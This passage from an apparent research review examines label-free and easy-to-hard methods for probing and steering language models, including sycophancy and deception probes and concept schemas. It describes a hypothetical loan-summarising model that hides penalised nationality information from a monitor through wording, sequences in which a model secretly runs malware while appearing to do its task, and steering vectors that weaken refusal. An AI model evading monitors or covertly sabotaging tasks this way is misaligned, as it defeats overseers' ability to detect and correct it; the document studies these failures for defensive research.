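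The result was similar for comments from news sites. When the prompt asked which comments were sexually explicit, nearly all the methods gave answers that matched the toxicity labels about as well as they matched the labels for sexual explicitness, or better. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, stresses that these prompts clearly named the desired concept. Naming a concept was therefore not enough to make a method find it.

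### Labels used to choose the sign and the layer

Canavan and colleagues used labels in two places besides the final scoring. First, neither the loss for contrast-consistent search nor principal component analysis determines which end of a probe means "true", so they chose whichever end scored higher against the true labels, much as Burns and colleagues had done. A probe that ranked a true example above a false one only 35% of the time would therefore be reported as scoring 65%. Second, they chose the layer on which contrast-consistent search did best on the original maths problems, which required the answers to those problems.

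Using labels to choose the sign and the layer favours the label-free methods, because a user without labels would have to choose them in some other way. The failures are therefore, if anything, worse than they look.

Burns and colleagues describe a way to find the sign without labels. If the probe puts two statements in opposite groups, one should be true and the other false. Joining them with "and" should then give a false statement, and joining them with "or" a true one, so the group that contains the "and" statement is the false one. They say this is possible in principle if the model can handle such combinations. The method also assumes that the two groups stand for true and false, and its answer is meaningless if they stand for something else, such as "Banana" and "Shed".

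### Better prompts and combined probes

If salience is the problem, a better prompt might make truth stand out more. Farquhar and colleagues found that label-free probes did better on TruthfulQA when the prompt told the model to interpret each question literally and avoid common myths, whether or not it also included a fictional Professor Smith. Laurito and colleagues repeated the test on another set of true and false claims. The instructions raised the accuracy of principal component analysis from 66% to 79%, close to the 81% that a probe trained with labels reached with every prompt.

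The labelled probe's steady accuracy suggests that the information was present throughout and that the prompt made it easier to find. But the researchers needed the answers to tell that one prompt was better. Farquhar and colleagues also warn that a probe might find what Professor Smith would say rather than what the model itself represents as true. Laurito and colleagues accept that normalising within groups does not solve this.

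Their normalisation also did not noticeably improve accuracy when Canavan and colleagues applied it to the maths problems with the professor. This may be because Alice's opinion was always one of two phrases, which form natural groups, whereas the professor's answer was a different number for each problem.

Canavan and colleagues had more success with ensembles, which combine many probes. One version goes through the first 128 or 256 principal components in order and uses each to label the training examples. A component gets a weight of +1 if its labels match those of the ensemble so far on more than half of the examples, and −1 otherwise. The other components can outvote the most salient one, even if it represents politics.

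On the political statements, only ensembles built from principal components followed factual correctness more closely than political leaning. These ensembles failed on the news comments, where the only method that did not follow toxicity instead of the requested concept was a prompting method that used the model's own answers as examples for the next round. That method had failed on the political statements. Without labels, nobody could have known which method to trust in each case.

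Another reply is to accept that a label-free method will find several truth-like features and to let people pick the right one. Burns has argued that there should be few to choose from. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict text from the internet.

### Internal coherence maximisation

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) presents internal coherence maximisation, an algorithm that searches for a set of labels instead of a direction. The algorithm uses the model's predictions, not its activations, but any supervised method could use the resulting labels, including one that computes a steering vector from them.

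The algorithm gives each set of labels a score:

U = α × Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

Here xᵢ is an example, such as a question with a proposed answer, and yᵢ is its label, "True" or "False". P is the probability that the model gives this label when the other labelled examples are in its prompt. The sum measures mutual predictability, which is high if the labels seem to follow one rule that the model can pick up. The labels would also be highly predictable if they were all "True", so the score subtracts a penalty for contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both being labelled "True".

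The search for a high score runs as follows:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model considers most probable, given the labelled ones.
3. If this creates a contradiction, compare the consistent ways of relabelling the two examples and take the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls, keep the change only with a certain probability, which is lower for larger falls and decreases as the search goes on.
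5. Repeat, sometimes returning to examples that already have labels, so that early mistakes can be corrected.

Step 3 is necessary because α is large (it starts at 50). Raising the probability of one label from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 50 × log(0.9/0.5), or about 29 points, while a contradiction subtracts only one or two.

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on the resulting labels and compared them with models fine-tuned on true or human labels:

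| Task | True or human labels | Internal coherence maximisation | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 78.1% (true) | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% (true) | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% (human) | 68.0% | 53.0% |

The last column shows results for contrast-consistent search using the best layer and sign. The comparison is still not like-for-like, because that method trains only a linear probe.

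The researchers also used machine labels of this kind to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched an assistant trained with human labels, scoring better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code. An earlier account, *Unsupervised Elicitation* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues), reported that an assistant based on the smaller Haiku 3.5 did better than one trained with human supervision.

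### How much the benchmarks show

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that much simpler methods did nearly as well as this method on the same datasets. Just putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt closed 53–93% of the gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. Much of the improvement therefore came from showing the model what kind of task it faced, and very little of it required correct labels. A method that reused the model's own answers as examples and removed contradictions closed 83–100% of the gap.

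They also found that the check for contradictions had let true labels into the TruthfulQA test. The check required answers to the same question to receive the same predicted label whenever their true labels matched. For example, the dataset lists London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg as wrong answers to a question about the biggest European city that does not host its national government. If the model recognises one as false, the check makes it label all four false. Wen and colleagues report that removing the check made results on TruthfulQA only moderately worse, so this leak probably explains only part of the high score.

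Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the algorithm. On the data about helpful replies, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. Without true labels, a user would not know when to stop the algorithm. With roughly 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, fine-tuning on true labels improved by about 10 points, while the simple label-free methods mostly did not improve. They did not run internal coherence maximisation at that size.

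### A preference for poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which they expected their method to fail. They imagined a user who prefers poems that mention the sun, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one mentioned it. The question in the prompt was which poem was better. The method did no better than chance, because the model's concept of a good poem did not include mentioning the sun.

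This failure differs from the one on the political statements. Nobody had told the model about the sun, so no method could have found the preference from the poems and that question alone. A few labelled pairs could have conveyed it, and so might one sentence in the prompt, although the researchers did not test that. On the political statements, the prompt named the concept, but most methods still followed another one. Labels can therefore supply a concept that is missing from the instructions, or keep a method on a concept that the instructions already name.

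Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as an answer to the objection that many features satisfy simple logical rules, but it answers the objection only partly. If every review ending in "Banana" were labelled "True" and every one ending in "Shed" were labelled "False", a model could easily predict each label from the others. Using the words "True" and "False" as labels helps steer the search towards truth, since the model already associates them with it, but the benchmarks contained no deliberate distraction to test whether this is enough.

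### From reading to steering

None of these experiments changed a model's activations, but they matter for steering because some label-free steering methods, such as the one by Zou and colleagues, also use the main component of differences between activations. In the example with "Banana" and "Shed", the main component is (1, 0). Adding it to an activation would change the entry for the wording but not the entry for the right answer.

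A direction that reads a concept poorly can still steer the model well. The direction (0.9, 0.44) would sort those reviews almost entirely by their last word, but adding it would still move the entry for the right answer by 0.44. Sadeghi and Becker found that good probes can steer badly, which is another reason not to treat one kind of result as a measure of the other.

The objection from Farquhar and colleagues also applies less directly to methods that start from two opposite words. Their proof assumes that it is unknown which half of a pair is true, so a probe can swap its answers on any set of questions without raising the loss. AntiPaSTO's template supplies the equivalent information, although the method can still pick up anything that always accompanies the word "honest".

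A direct test would add the directions these methods found in the political statements to the model's activations, then measure whether the model's answers became more accurate or moved to the left or right. Scoring the test would require labels for both factual correctness and political leaning.

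## How the choice of concept list decides what is controlled

To score that test, somebody must first decide that factual correctness and political leaning are separate concepts and that both matter. Such decisions make up a concept schema, the fixed list of concepts a method looks for, with their definitions, opposites and relations. Whoever writes the schema decides which concepts to leave out, how finely to divide the rest, what counts as the opposite of each, and which can change independently. Each decision affects the examples a method learns from, and so the direction it finds.

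Take honesty as an illustration. Suppose a user asks an assistant whether a cover letter contains any spelling mistakes. There are two, both on the second page, and the letter also names the wrong company. These invented replies show the training pair that each version of the concept might produce:

| Version of the concept | Positive example | Negative example |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, as opposed to dishonest | "There are two." | "There are none." |
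| Honest, as opposed to tactful | "There are two, and they look careless." | "There are two small ones, which are easy to fix." |
| Not lying | "There are two." | "There are none." |
| Not misleading | "There are two." | "The first page has no mistakes." |
| Volunteering bad news | "There are two, and you've named the wrong company." | "There are two." |

The reply "There are two" is a positive example in three rows and a negative one in the last. Both replies in the second row are true, so a vector built from such pairs could make a model blunter without making it more truthful. The first and third rows contain the same pair, so a plain contrast between honest and dishonest answers may have no effect on misleading answers or withheld bad news.

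### What counts as the opposite

Research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, shows how much the choice of opposite matters. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) computed a vector by taking a Llama model's average activation when it disagreed with a user and subtracting its average when it agreed. This in effect made disagreement the opposite of sycophancy. Buchan then tested the vector on the model, which has 8 billion parameters, using both sides of 25 topics, such as "the Earth is flat" and "the Earth is round".

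Steering reduced agreement by 89% on topics where the unsteered model agreed with both sides, such as whether cats or dogs are better. But it also reduced agreement with correct statements about settled facts, by 14% in one analysis and 20% in another. The model became less likely to agree that the Earth is round. A test that used only false statements would have missed this, because the unsteered model agreed with them less than 6% of the time, so its agreement could hardly fall further.

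The much larger drop on matters of opinion shows that the vector did more than push every answer towards "no". But it also reduced a kind of agreement that users would want to keep. Clark's two-word method involves the same choice, since somebody has to pick the word that goes with "honest".

### How finely to divide a concept

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, used a finer division. They counted agreeing with a user who claims that 18 − 12 is 5 as sycophantic agreement, and agreeing with a user who correctly says 6 as genuine agreement. Exaggerated praise of the user was a third category. They included only questions that the model could answer correctly without pressure, so that they would not mistake ignorance for sycophancy.

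One study computed a mean difference for each of three behaviours (sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise) in a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. In the early layers, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. Steering towards sycophantic agreement then left genuine agreement and praise largely unchanged.

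This suggests that Buchan's vector affected true statements partly because the schema contained only one kind of agreement. The layer may also have contributed, since Buchan's main tests used layer 8, and in the Qwen model the two kinds of agreement separated only in later layers. Buchan found that the two kinds were distinguishable in the Llama model's activations at layer 8, but a vector computed from agreement as a whole could not reflect that difference. But dividing agreement into two kinds requires an answer key, which does not exist for matters of opinion.

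A longer list does not always give finer control. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) took 16 types of deception from a published taxonomy, including white lies, evasion and concealment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote an honest and a dishonest instruction for each type. The researchers put the same factual statements after both instructions and trained probes to tell which instruction a model had received.

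In a comparison of 2,000 probes on a Gemma model, the choice of contrasting instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts, which people might have spent time collecting, explained only 2.5%.

The researchers then measured how often each probe ranked a deceptive reply above an honest one, where guessing gives 0.5. Across ten datasets, the probe for a generic honest/dishonest pair averaged 0.689, and the best single alternative averaged 0.721. Choosing the best type of deception for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but that figure is somewhat inflated because they chose after seeing the results. When they generated new examples of each type, the matching probe beat the generic one for 12 of the 16 types, but it was among the three best probes for only eight.

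The probes for white lies, evasion, exaggeration and three other types also gave very similar scores, with an average correlation of 0.85, so the sixteen names produced far fewer than sixteen distinct detectors.

### One word, several clusters

Even a single entry on the list can cover several patterns in the activations. Suppose dishonest activations form two equally large clusters, with lies at (0, 0) and misleading answers at (0, 4), and their honest counterparts are at (2, 0) and (0, 6). The mean difference from dishonest to honest activations is then (1, 1). Adding it moves the lies to (1, 1) and the misleading answers to (1, 5), so neither group reaches its honest counterpart.

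If 90% of the examples are lies, the mean difference becomes (1.8, 0.2). Shifting by that amount works well for lies, but it moves misleading answers only a tenth of the way towards (0, 6) and mostly pushes them sideways. Whoever collected the examples set that proportion, perhaps without noticing.

Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* that adding the difference between two groups' mean activations is the least disruptive way to turn one group into the other if each group forms a single bell-shaped cloud and both clouds have the same shape. But they found that activations for one concept could form several clusters, and that clustering the activations for harmful instructions produced coherent groups of text.

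Their method splits each side into clusters and matches them so that the activations move as little as possible. To steer a new activation, it averages the clusters' shifts, giving nearby clusters more weight. In the example, a lie at (0, 0) would move mostly towards (2, 0). The researchers report better control than with a single vector.

Clustering makes the control more detailed without adding names to the concept list. Someone would still have to look at the clusters to learn that one contains lies and another misleading answers. The algorithm also returns as many clusters as the experimenter requests, so finding several does not by itself prove that the model represents several concepts.

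### A concept missing from the list

A schema may also omit a concept that the steering vector changes. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) examined vectors for behaviours such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. None of the vectors was designed to affect refusal, but steering raised the success rate of simple attacks (the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer) by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. The paper writes these differences with a percent sign.

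The researchers attribute this to overlap between the steering vectors and refusal. They computed a refusal direction as the mean difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. A steering vector that points partly opposite to this direction makes the model less likely to refuse.

Suppose that the honesty vector is (2, 1), as in the earlier example, and that refusal lies along (0, −1). Then v·r is −1, so adding the honesty vector also reduces refusal by 1. Subtracting the overlap gives

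v − (v·r)r = (2, 1) − (0, 1) = (2, 0)

The new vector still points largely towards honesty and no longer has any component along the refusal direction.

Cosine similarity with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in how much different vectors changed one attack's success rate in five of the six models, but almost none in the smallest model. Subtracting the overlap reduced the average change in success rates by only 11–25%, depending on the model. Overlap with this one direction is therefore a good warning sign but accounts for only part of the effect. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal involves several directions, and that later layers may partly restore what the subtraction removed.

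Ordinary users could also notice the overlap. The vector for self-awareness made one family of models refuse fewer harmless requests, while a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights made the models refuse more.

In a follow-up, Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, let training find the direction to remove. The training aims to restore refusal of harmful requests while keeping the steered text close to the original steered text and avoiding extra refusals of harmless requests. The table gives the average success rate of attacks:

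| Condition | Qwen, 7 billion | Qwen, 14 billion | Llama, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Training could evidently separate the harmful part of these vectors from most of the useful part. This repair was possible only because the researchers had added refusal to the list of concepts to protect and supplied both harmful and harmless requests. The same training would not protect a concept that nobody had put on the list.

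### Concepts that change together

As the example with politeness and formality showed, no method can separate two concepts that always change together in its training pairs. Honesty often changes together with obedience. When a model is told to be honest, a true answer follows the instruction and a false one breaks it.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, reversed this relationship. They asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model questions such as "What is 7+6?" and told it to answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, while the wrong one, "[11]", followed it. All but one of the existing probes for truth, lying or deception ranked the wrong answers higher, with scores of 0.03 to 0.39, where chance is 0.5. The honesty direction based on work by Zou and colleagues scored 0.07. The only probe that did well,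 at 0.96, ranked answers almost entirely the wrong way round in another test.

The researchers then trained a new probe on simple true and false statements and on questions where the instruction was to give a wrong answer, so that truth and obedience no longer went together. The new probe scored 1.00 on the formatting test, as expected, because the researchers had designed the training data for that purpose.

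A better test used characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers placed true and false answers after the same description of a character, so a probe could not use the description to tell them apart. The new probe scored 0.98 on this test. Two earlier probes scored below chance, although they had done well when only the false answers followed such a description. These experiments measured detection, not steering, but steering with a vector from the same confounded pairs could change obedience along with honesty.

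A schema for honesty might need to separate other concepts besides obedience. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reviews cases in which deception probes tracked negation, or the probability or style of the text. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes earlier work in which a truth direction learned only from affirmative statements mixed truth with whether a statement was affirmative or negative, until negated statements were added. *AutoLexSteer* notes that positive and negative prompts also often differ in length, syntax and answer format.

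### Unnamed information in a named concept

Concept leakage, as with the "sports" concept that hid information about gender, can occur even when all the labels are correct. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) reviews leakage in models that make predictions through a layer of named concepts. One proposed cause is a concept list that is too short for the task. Because training rewards accurate predictions, the model stores the missing information in the concepts it has. Another proposed cause is that the concepts are entangled, although many designs treat them as independent.

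Suppose a concept list includes honesty but not tact. The model still has to predict how blunt a reply will be, so it could give honesty a value of 0.9 before a blunt true reply and 0.7 before a gentle true one. Both values correctly indicate honesty, but a user who raised the value from 0.7 to 0.9 would get a reply that was blunter and no more honest.

The survey also describes a test in which researchers covered the part of a picture that showed a concept. The image models still gave values for the covered concept, so they must have used something else in the picture. Proposed remedies include arranging related concepts in a hierarchy, adding unlabelled concepts, and letting some information bypass the concept layer. Steerling-8B uses the last two, which make the model less likely to encode extra information in its named concepts but leave more of its computation outside the concept list.

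### Who writes the definition

A flat-earther who says the Earth is flat is wrong but may be sincere. If a model plays that character, somebody has to decide whether its statement is a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count it as a lie because they define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the default assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. They reason that the user sees the same falsehood whether or not the character believes it.

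The developer of a role-playing game might prefer to define honesty by the character's beliefs. In the test with shared descriptions, that definition would reverse every label, so the new probe's score would fall from 0.98 to 0.02 without any change to the model or the probe.

Research cited in *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found that experts also disagree about whether many behaviours are sycophantic, although they consistently recognise unwarranted praise as sycophancy. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) proposes three modes of sycophancy based on personality traits. One combines gentleness, flexibility and dependence with low prudence, while another involves strategic flattery and low sincerity. These modes do not match Vennemeyer and colleagues' distinction between agreement and praise, because a model might agree with a false claim in either of these two modes. Vectors built from the two schemas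 would therefore control different things, even if both were labelled "sycophancy".

### Written rules compared with labels

A schema can also include rules about how concepts relate, such as a rule that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Song and Hoehndorf, 2026) tests whether such rules can replace labels on individual concepts, using small image networks rather than language models.

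In their clearest experiment, a network saw pictures of two handwritten digits and learned only from their sum. To get the sum right, it did not need to identify each digit correctly. It could, for example, assign the digits to the wrong pictures. The researchers added rules in three stages:

1. Each picture shows exactly one digit.
2. Every digit is either even or odd, and never both.
3. The first digit is usually no larger than the second. The researchers had arranged the pairs to make this true.

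The last rule was soft, so breaking it made a combination less likely but not impossible. The method multiplies the probability of each combination by e^(−βc), where c is the cost of the broken rules and β sets the overall strength of the rules. Suppose the sum is 7 and the network assigns equal probability to (3, 4) and (4, 3). With β and the cost both set to 1, the method multiplies the probability of (4, 3), which breaks the rule, by 0.37. If these are the only two options, their probabilities become 0.73 and 0.27.

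The researchers scored the digits with F1, where 1 is perfect:

| Training information besides the sum | F1 for the digits |
|---|---|
| No rules | 0.222 |
| Rule 1 | 0.211 |
| Rules 1 and 2 | 0.260 |
| Rules 1, 2 and 3 | 0.498 |
| Rule 1 and digit labels with weight 0.1 | 0.282 |
| Rule 1 and digit labels with weight 1 | 0.895 |

The networks got about 98–99% of the sums right in all six cases, so their accuracy on the sums did not show whether they had learned the digits. Only the ordering rule helped much, because it supplied information that the sums lacked. By the same reasoning, a rule that no reply can be both honest and dishonest would not help a model distinguish honesty from bluntness.

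Labels that identified the digits worked much better than the best set of rules, but labels given a low weight in training did worse than the full set of rules. Song and Hoehndorf describe this supervision as sparse, but they varied how much weight the labels had, not how many there were, so the experiment does not show how few labels would be enough.

The rules also helped more when the researchers applied them again after training. They chose the most probable pair of digits given the network's estimates, its predicted sum and all three rules. This raised F1 to 0.915, because a sum leaves few possible pairs. In a second task, networks learned traffic concepts, such as red lights and pedestrians, from labels that indicated only whether to stop. The extra step made no difference in this task, and the rules raised F1 only from 0.332 to 0.362, compared with 0.456 for full concept labels.

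### Schemas hidden in labelled data

Supporters of concept lists can reply that any labelled dataset also relies on a schema. Someone who collects honest and dishonest answers has chosen an opposite for honesty, a level of detail and a set of concepts to hold constant, even if they never wrote these choices down. The probes that followed obedience support this reply, because their training data linked honesty to obedience even though no one had listed obedience as part of the concept.

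Writing the schema down makes some errors easier to find, because researchers can check a stated assumption against labels. Song and Hoehndorf accepted a traffic rule only if it conflicted with less than 5% of the real concept labels. For a version of the data with 21 concepts, they found no rule that the labels supported, so they used none. The check needed labels, but it matters because when they deliberately added a false rule to the digit task, it pulled the results towards the wrong digits.

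Omissions are harder to find, even in a written list. Von Klinski and colleagues tested for three confounding concepts: obedience, the probability of the text, and the beliefs of a character. On a Gemma model, one existing probe passed all three tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.17 on the answers given after a character's description. The cause of this failure was a concept missing from the list.

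When a model supplies the labels, it adds its own rules for where each concept begins and ends. In *ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a system for controlling robots, a language model writes a list of concepts, such as whether an object is inside a container. A vision-language model then answers yes or no for each concept in each image. People can read the list, but the vision-language model's answers determine how far inside the container an object has to be to count as inside. Similarly, the instructions that Claude wrote for Natarajan and colleagues determined where a white lie ended and evasion began.

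In the cover letter example, a labelling model might have to decide whether "There are two" is honest when the letter also names the wrong company. If it always labels such omissions as honest, its labels will be consistent and the resulting vector may be stable, but steering with that vector will not make the model volunteer bad news. If the labelling model also rates the steered text, as Mistral did for Steerling-8B, it will miss the same kind of omission there.

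People can expose such a hidden schema by labelling cases where the label depends on the definition used, such as the misleading reply about the first page. A larger check is possible for some concepts. For the dataset of characters with false beliefs, a Llama model filtered out unsuitable answers. Von Klinski then checked the remaining questions, labels and answers by hand, leaving 8,916 answers. Every question had a settled yes-or-no answer, so a person could tell when a label was wrong.

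## What can be checked when people cannot label the concept

Von Klinski could check the labels by hand because people already knew the answers to the questions, which is often not the case for harder material. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) notes that people who have or are studying for a PhD can get up to 40% of the answers wrong on some specialised physics problems. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising AI systems on work that people cannot fully judge.

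Label-free methods would be most useful for concepts people cannot label, but those are also the hardest cases in which to test them. If people have true labels for a task, they can measure a method's accuracy, but they could also train on the labels instead. Without labels, a method that finds the wrong concept still scores every input, and the scores may look normal. Canavan and colleagues imagine somebody using such a method to catch AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice, where the method could fail undetected until the failure became catastrophic.

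### Labels that depend on what the model believes

People may also be unable to label text that is easy to understand. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) consider strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something. To label an example, people have to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do, and the text may not show either.

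In one example, a model summarises loan applications for a second copy of itself, which makes the decision. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured backgrounds in more critical language. It may have planned to hide the information, or it may just have acquired a habit of wording. A detector of strategic deception should respond to a plan but not to a habit, so researchers would have to work out which it was before using this example to grade a detector.

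A model prompted to play a dishonest character may only be following instructions. Other prompts that seem to make a model lie may instead change what it treats as true.

Smith and colleagues suggest changing the situation and seeing how the behaviour changes. For example, a dog may whine at the door as if it needs the toilet, then go out and play. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably learned a habit. A comparable test for the loan model might be to tell it that the second copy ignores tone. Such tests can support a label, but people still have to design them and interpret the results.

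Researchers could also train a detector on simple deception and hope that it works on complex cases. Smith and colleagues note that this kind of generalisation has often worked in machine learning, but researchers would still need complex examples to check whether it worked here.

### Training on easy questions

Easy-to-hard generalisation applies the same idea to any task. People label easy examples, and researchers train on them and rely on the result to hold for hard ones. Canavan and colleagues used the following version:

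1. Take simple statements that compare two numbers, such as "Sixty is larger than fifty", each with a label saying whether it is true.
2. Add a positive and a negative answer to each statement, and record the activations at the last token, as in contrast-consistent search.
3. Train a linear probe on the labels.
4. Use the same probe, unchanged, on the hard task, such as judging solutions to maths problems.

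The easy labels also settle the sign, so the user doesn't need labels from the hard task for that.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made the test harder by using models that sometimes gave wrong answers. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes if it contained "Bob". When the task was addition, for example, the model had to accept a sum for Bob only if its first digit was one too high. The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

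They measured performance with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the ranking score AxBench also uses for detection. If two true statements score 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the true statement scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs. The AUROC is therefore 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

A probe that imitated Bob's answers averaged an AUROC of 0.53, and a probe trained on true labels for Alice's questions averaged 0.87. Each method's reported score is the share of this gap it recovered, so an AUROC of 0.70 would count as 50%.

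| Method | Training questions | Labels in training | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions | Yes | 75% |
| Contrast-consistent search | Alice's easy questions | No | 54% |
| Principal component of the differences | Alice's easy questions | No | 54% |
| Contrast-consistent search | All questions | No | 15% |
| Principal component of the differences | All questions | No | 36% |

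The label-free methods used labels only to choose the sign. They did much better when trained on questions that the model answered truthfully and people could check, even though the training did not use the answers. People can therefore help just by choosing which questions to trust.

Mallen and colleagues needed true answers to Bob's hard questions to score the probes, so these questions had to be ones people could answer, though they were harder than the training questions. Every experiment of this kind can only show how well a probe trained on easy questions works on harder ones that people can still check. Users have to assume that the trend continues for questions people cannot check.

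Other early results on generalizing from easy problems to hard ones were mixed. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, a model given ten third-grade problems in its prompt did almost as well on college problems as one given college problems. But in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), models trained only on easy chess puzzles underperformed on hard ones. The difficulty ratings came from human play, and puzzles that are easy for people can be hard for a model.

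### When an easy probe stops working

A probe trained on the number comparisons that Canavan and colleagues used can learn the wrong concept. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) discusses published results for probes trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements. These probes were right 7% of the time in a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters and 55% of the time in one with 70 billion. A probe that tracked only whether the first number was bigger would score 100% on "larger than" statements and 0% on "smaller than" statements, which is close to the smaller model's 7%.

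Training on both kinds of statement can prevent this particular mistake. In both models, probes trained this way were right 97% of the time on statements about Spanish and English translations. But users can add the missing contrast only if they think of it.

Extra reasoning steps can also cause failures. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", then tested them on lists of five cities. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe's AUROC on the longer lists was 0.57. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the activations contained information that the first probe did not detect.

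Some of their probes failed when the researchers changed the wording. A probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. In layers 4 to 10, however, it almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. Someone who tested it only on statements without "not" would have had no reason to reject those layers.

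*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar problem with different kinds of truth and lying. Probes in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored above 0.95 on the kind they were trained on, but one trained on a particular kind of lying scored only about 0.28 on five other types of truth. A probe trained on all the kinds did well on all of them, which is a reason to collect varied easy examples. But variety may not always help. In preliminary tests on maths problems, Canavan and colleagues found that adding other simple true and false statements to the number comparisons made little difference.

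### Spotting rare malicious commands

Canavan and colleagues also tested easy-to-hard and label-free methods on security data. Each example was a sequence of ten computer commands, mostly written by GPT-4o mini. In the safe sequences, the model did an assigned task. In the malicious ones, it downloaded and ran a dummy malware program while appearing to do the task.

Attacks are rare, so a collection of real commands would contain few or no malicious examples, and nobody could reliably rebalance it without labels. The researchers therefore trained on collections in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe.

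When 99% or 100% of the examples were safe, only easy-to-hard generalisation exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, reaching 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Its probe is trained on number comparisons rather than the collection of commands, so the shortage of malicious examples cannot affect it. With an 8-billion-parameter model, however, the method reached only 0.67, whereas contrast-consistent search reached 0.75 on the balanced collection.

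Even 0.87 could be too low for a rare threat, because a random safe sequence looks more suspicious than a random malicious one 13% of the time. With 10,000 safe sequences and one attack, someone starting from the most suspicious sequence would read about 1,300 safe ones, on average, before reaching the attack.

The data also contained an unintended clue, because a weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A probe could therefore have scored well partly by recognising that model's writing. In their shorter account, Canavan and colleagues attribute the low scores on balanced data partly to another irrelevant feature, the length of the answers.

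The effect of an unbalanced collection is hard to predict. On maths problems, the two label-free probes did about as well or better when every training solution was wrong, but much worse when every solution was right. The researchers had expected both cases to hurt performance, because subtracting the average activation for each answer should then also remove the information about truth. A user without labels wouldn't know which kind of collection they had.

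### Questions with no right answer

A method would be safer if it gave uncertain scores to questions the model could not answer. To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as the view that the right to bear arms is a fundamental part of personal liberty. A good method should score correct solutions high, wrong ones low, and opinions in between.

They measured relative confidence, which is

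½ × variance of the maths scores / variance of all the scores

The full collection contains equal shares of maths and politics. These invented scores show how the measure works:

| Maths scores | Political scores | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Half −2, half 2 | All 0 | 100% |
| Half −2, half 2 | Half −2, half 2 | 50% |
| Half 2, half 4 | Half −4, half −2 | 5% |

The top row is the ideal. In the middle row, the method is equally confident about both subjects. In the bottom row, it has mostly learned to tell maths from politics.

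Every label-free and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. Contrast-consistent search mistakenly separated the two subjects, while a prompting method that reused the model's own answers marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. A supervised probe did well, but the researchers had trained it with a target of 0.5 for opinions, so someone had already decided which questions had no right answer.

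The mixture is artificial, as Canavan and colleagues acknowledge, and a more natural one might not lead a probe to separate subjects. But the prompting method's failure did not depend on the mixture being artificial. A user who treated the method's confident scores as reliable would have accepted political opinions as facts.

### Combining easy labels with unlabelled data

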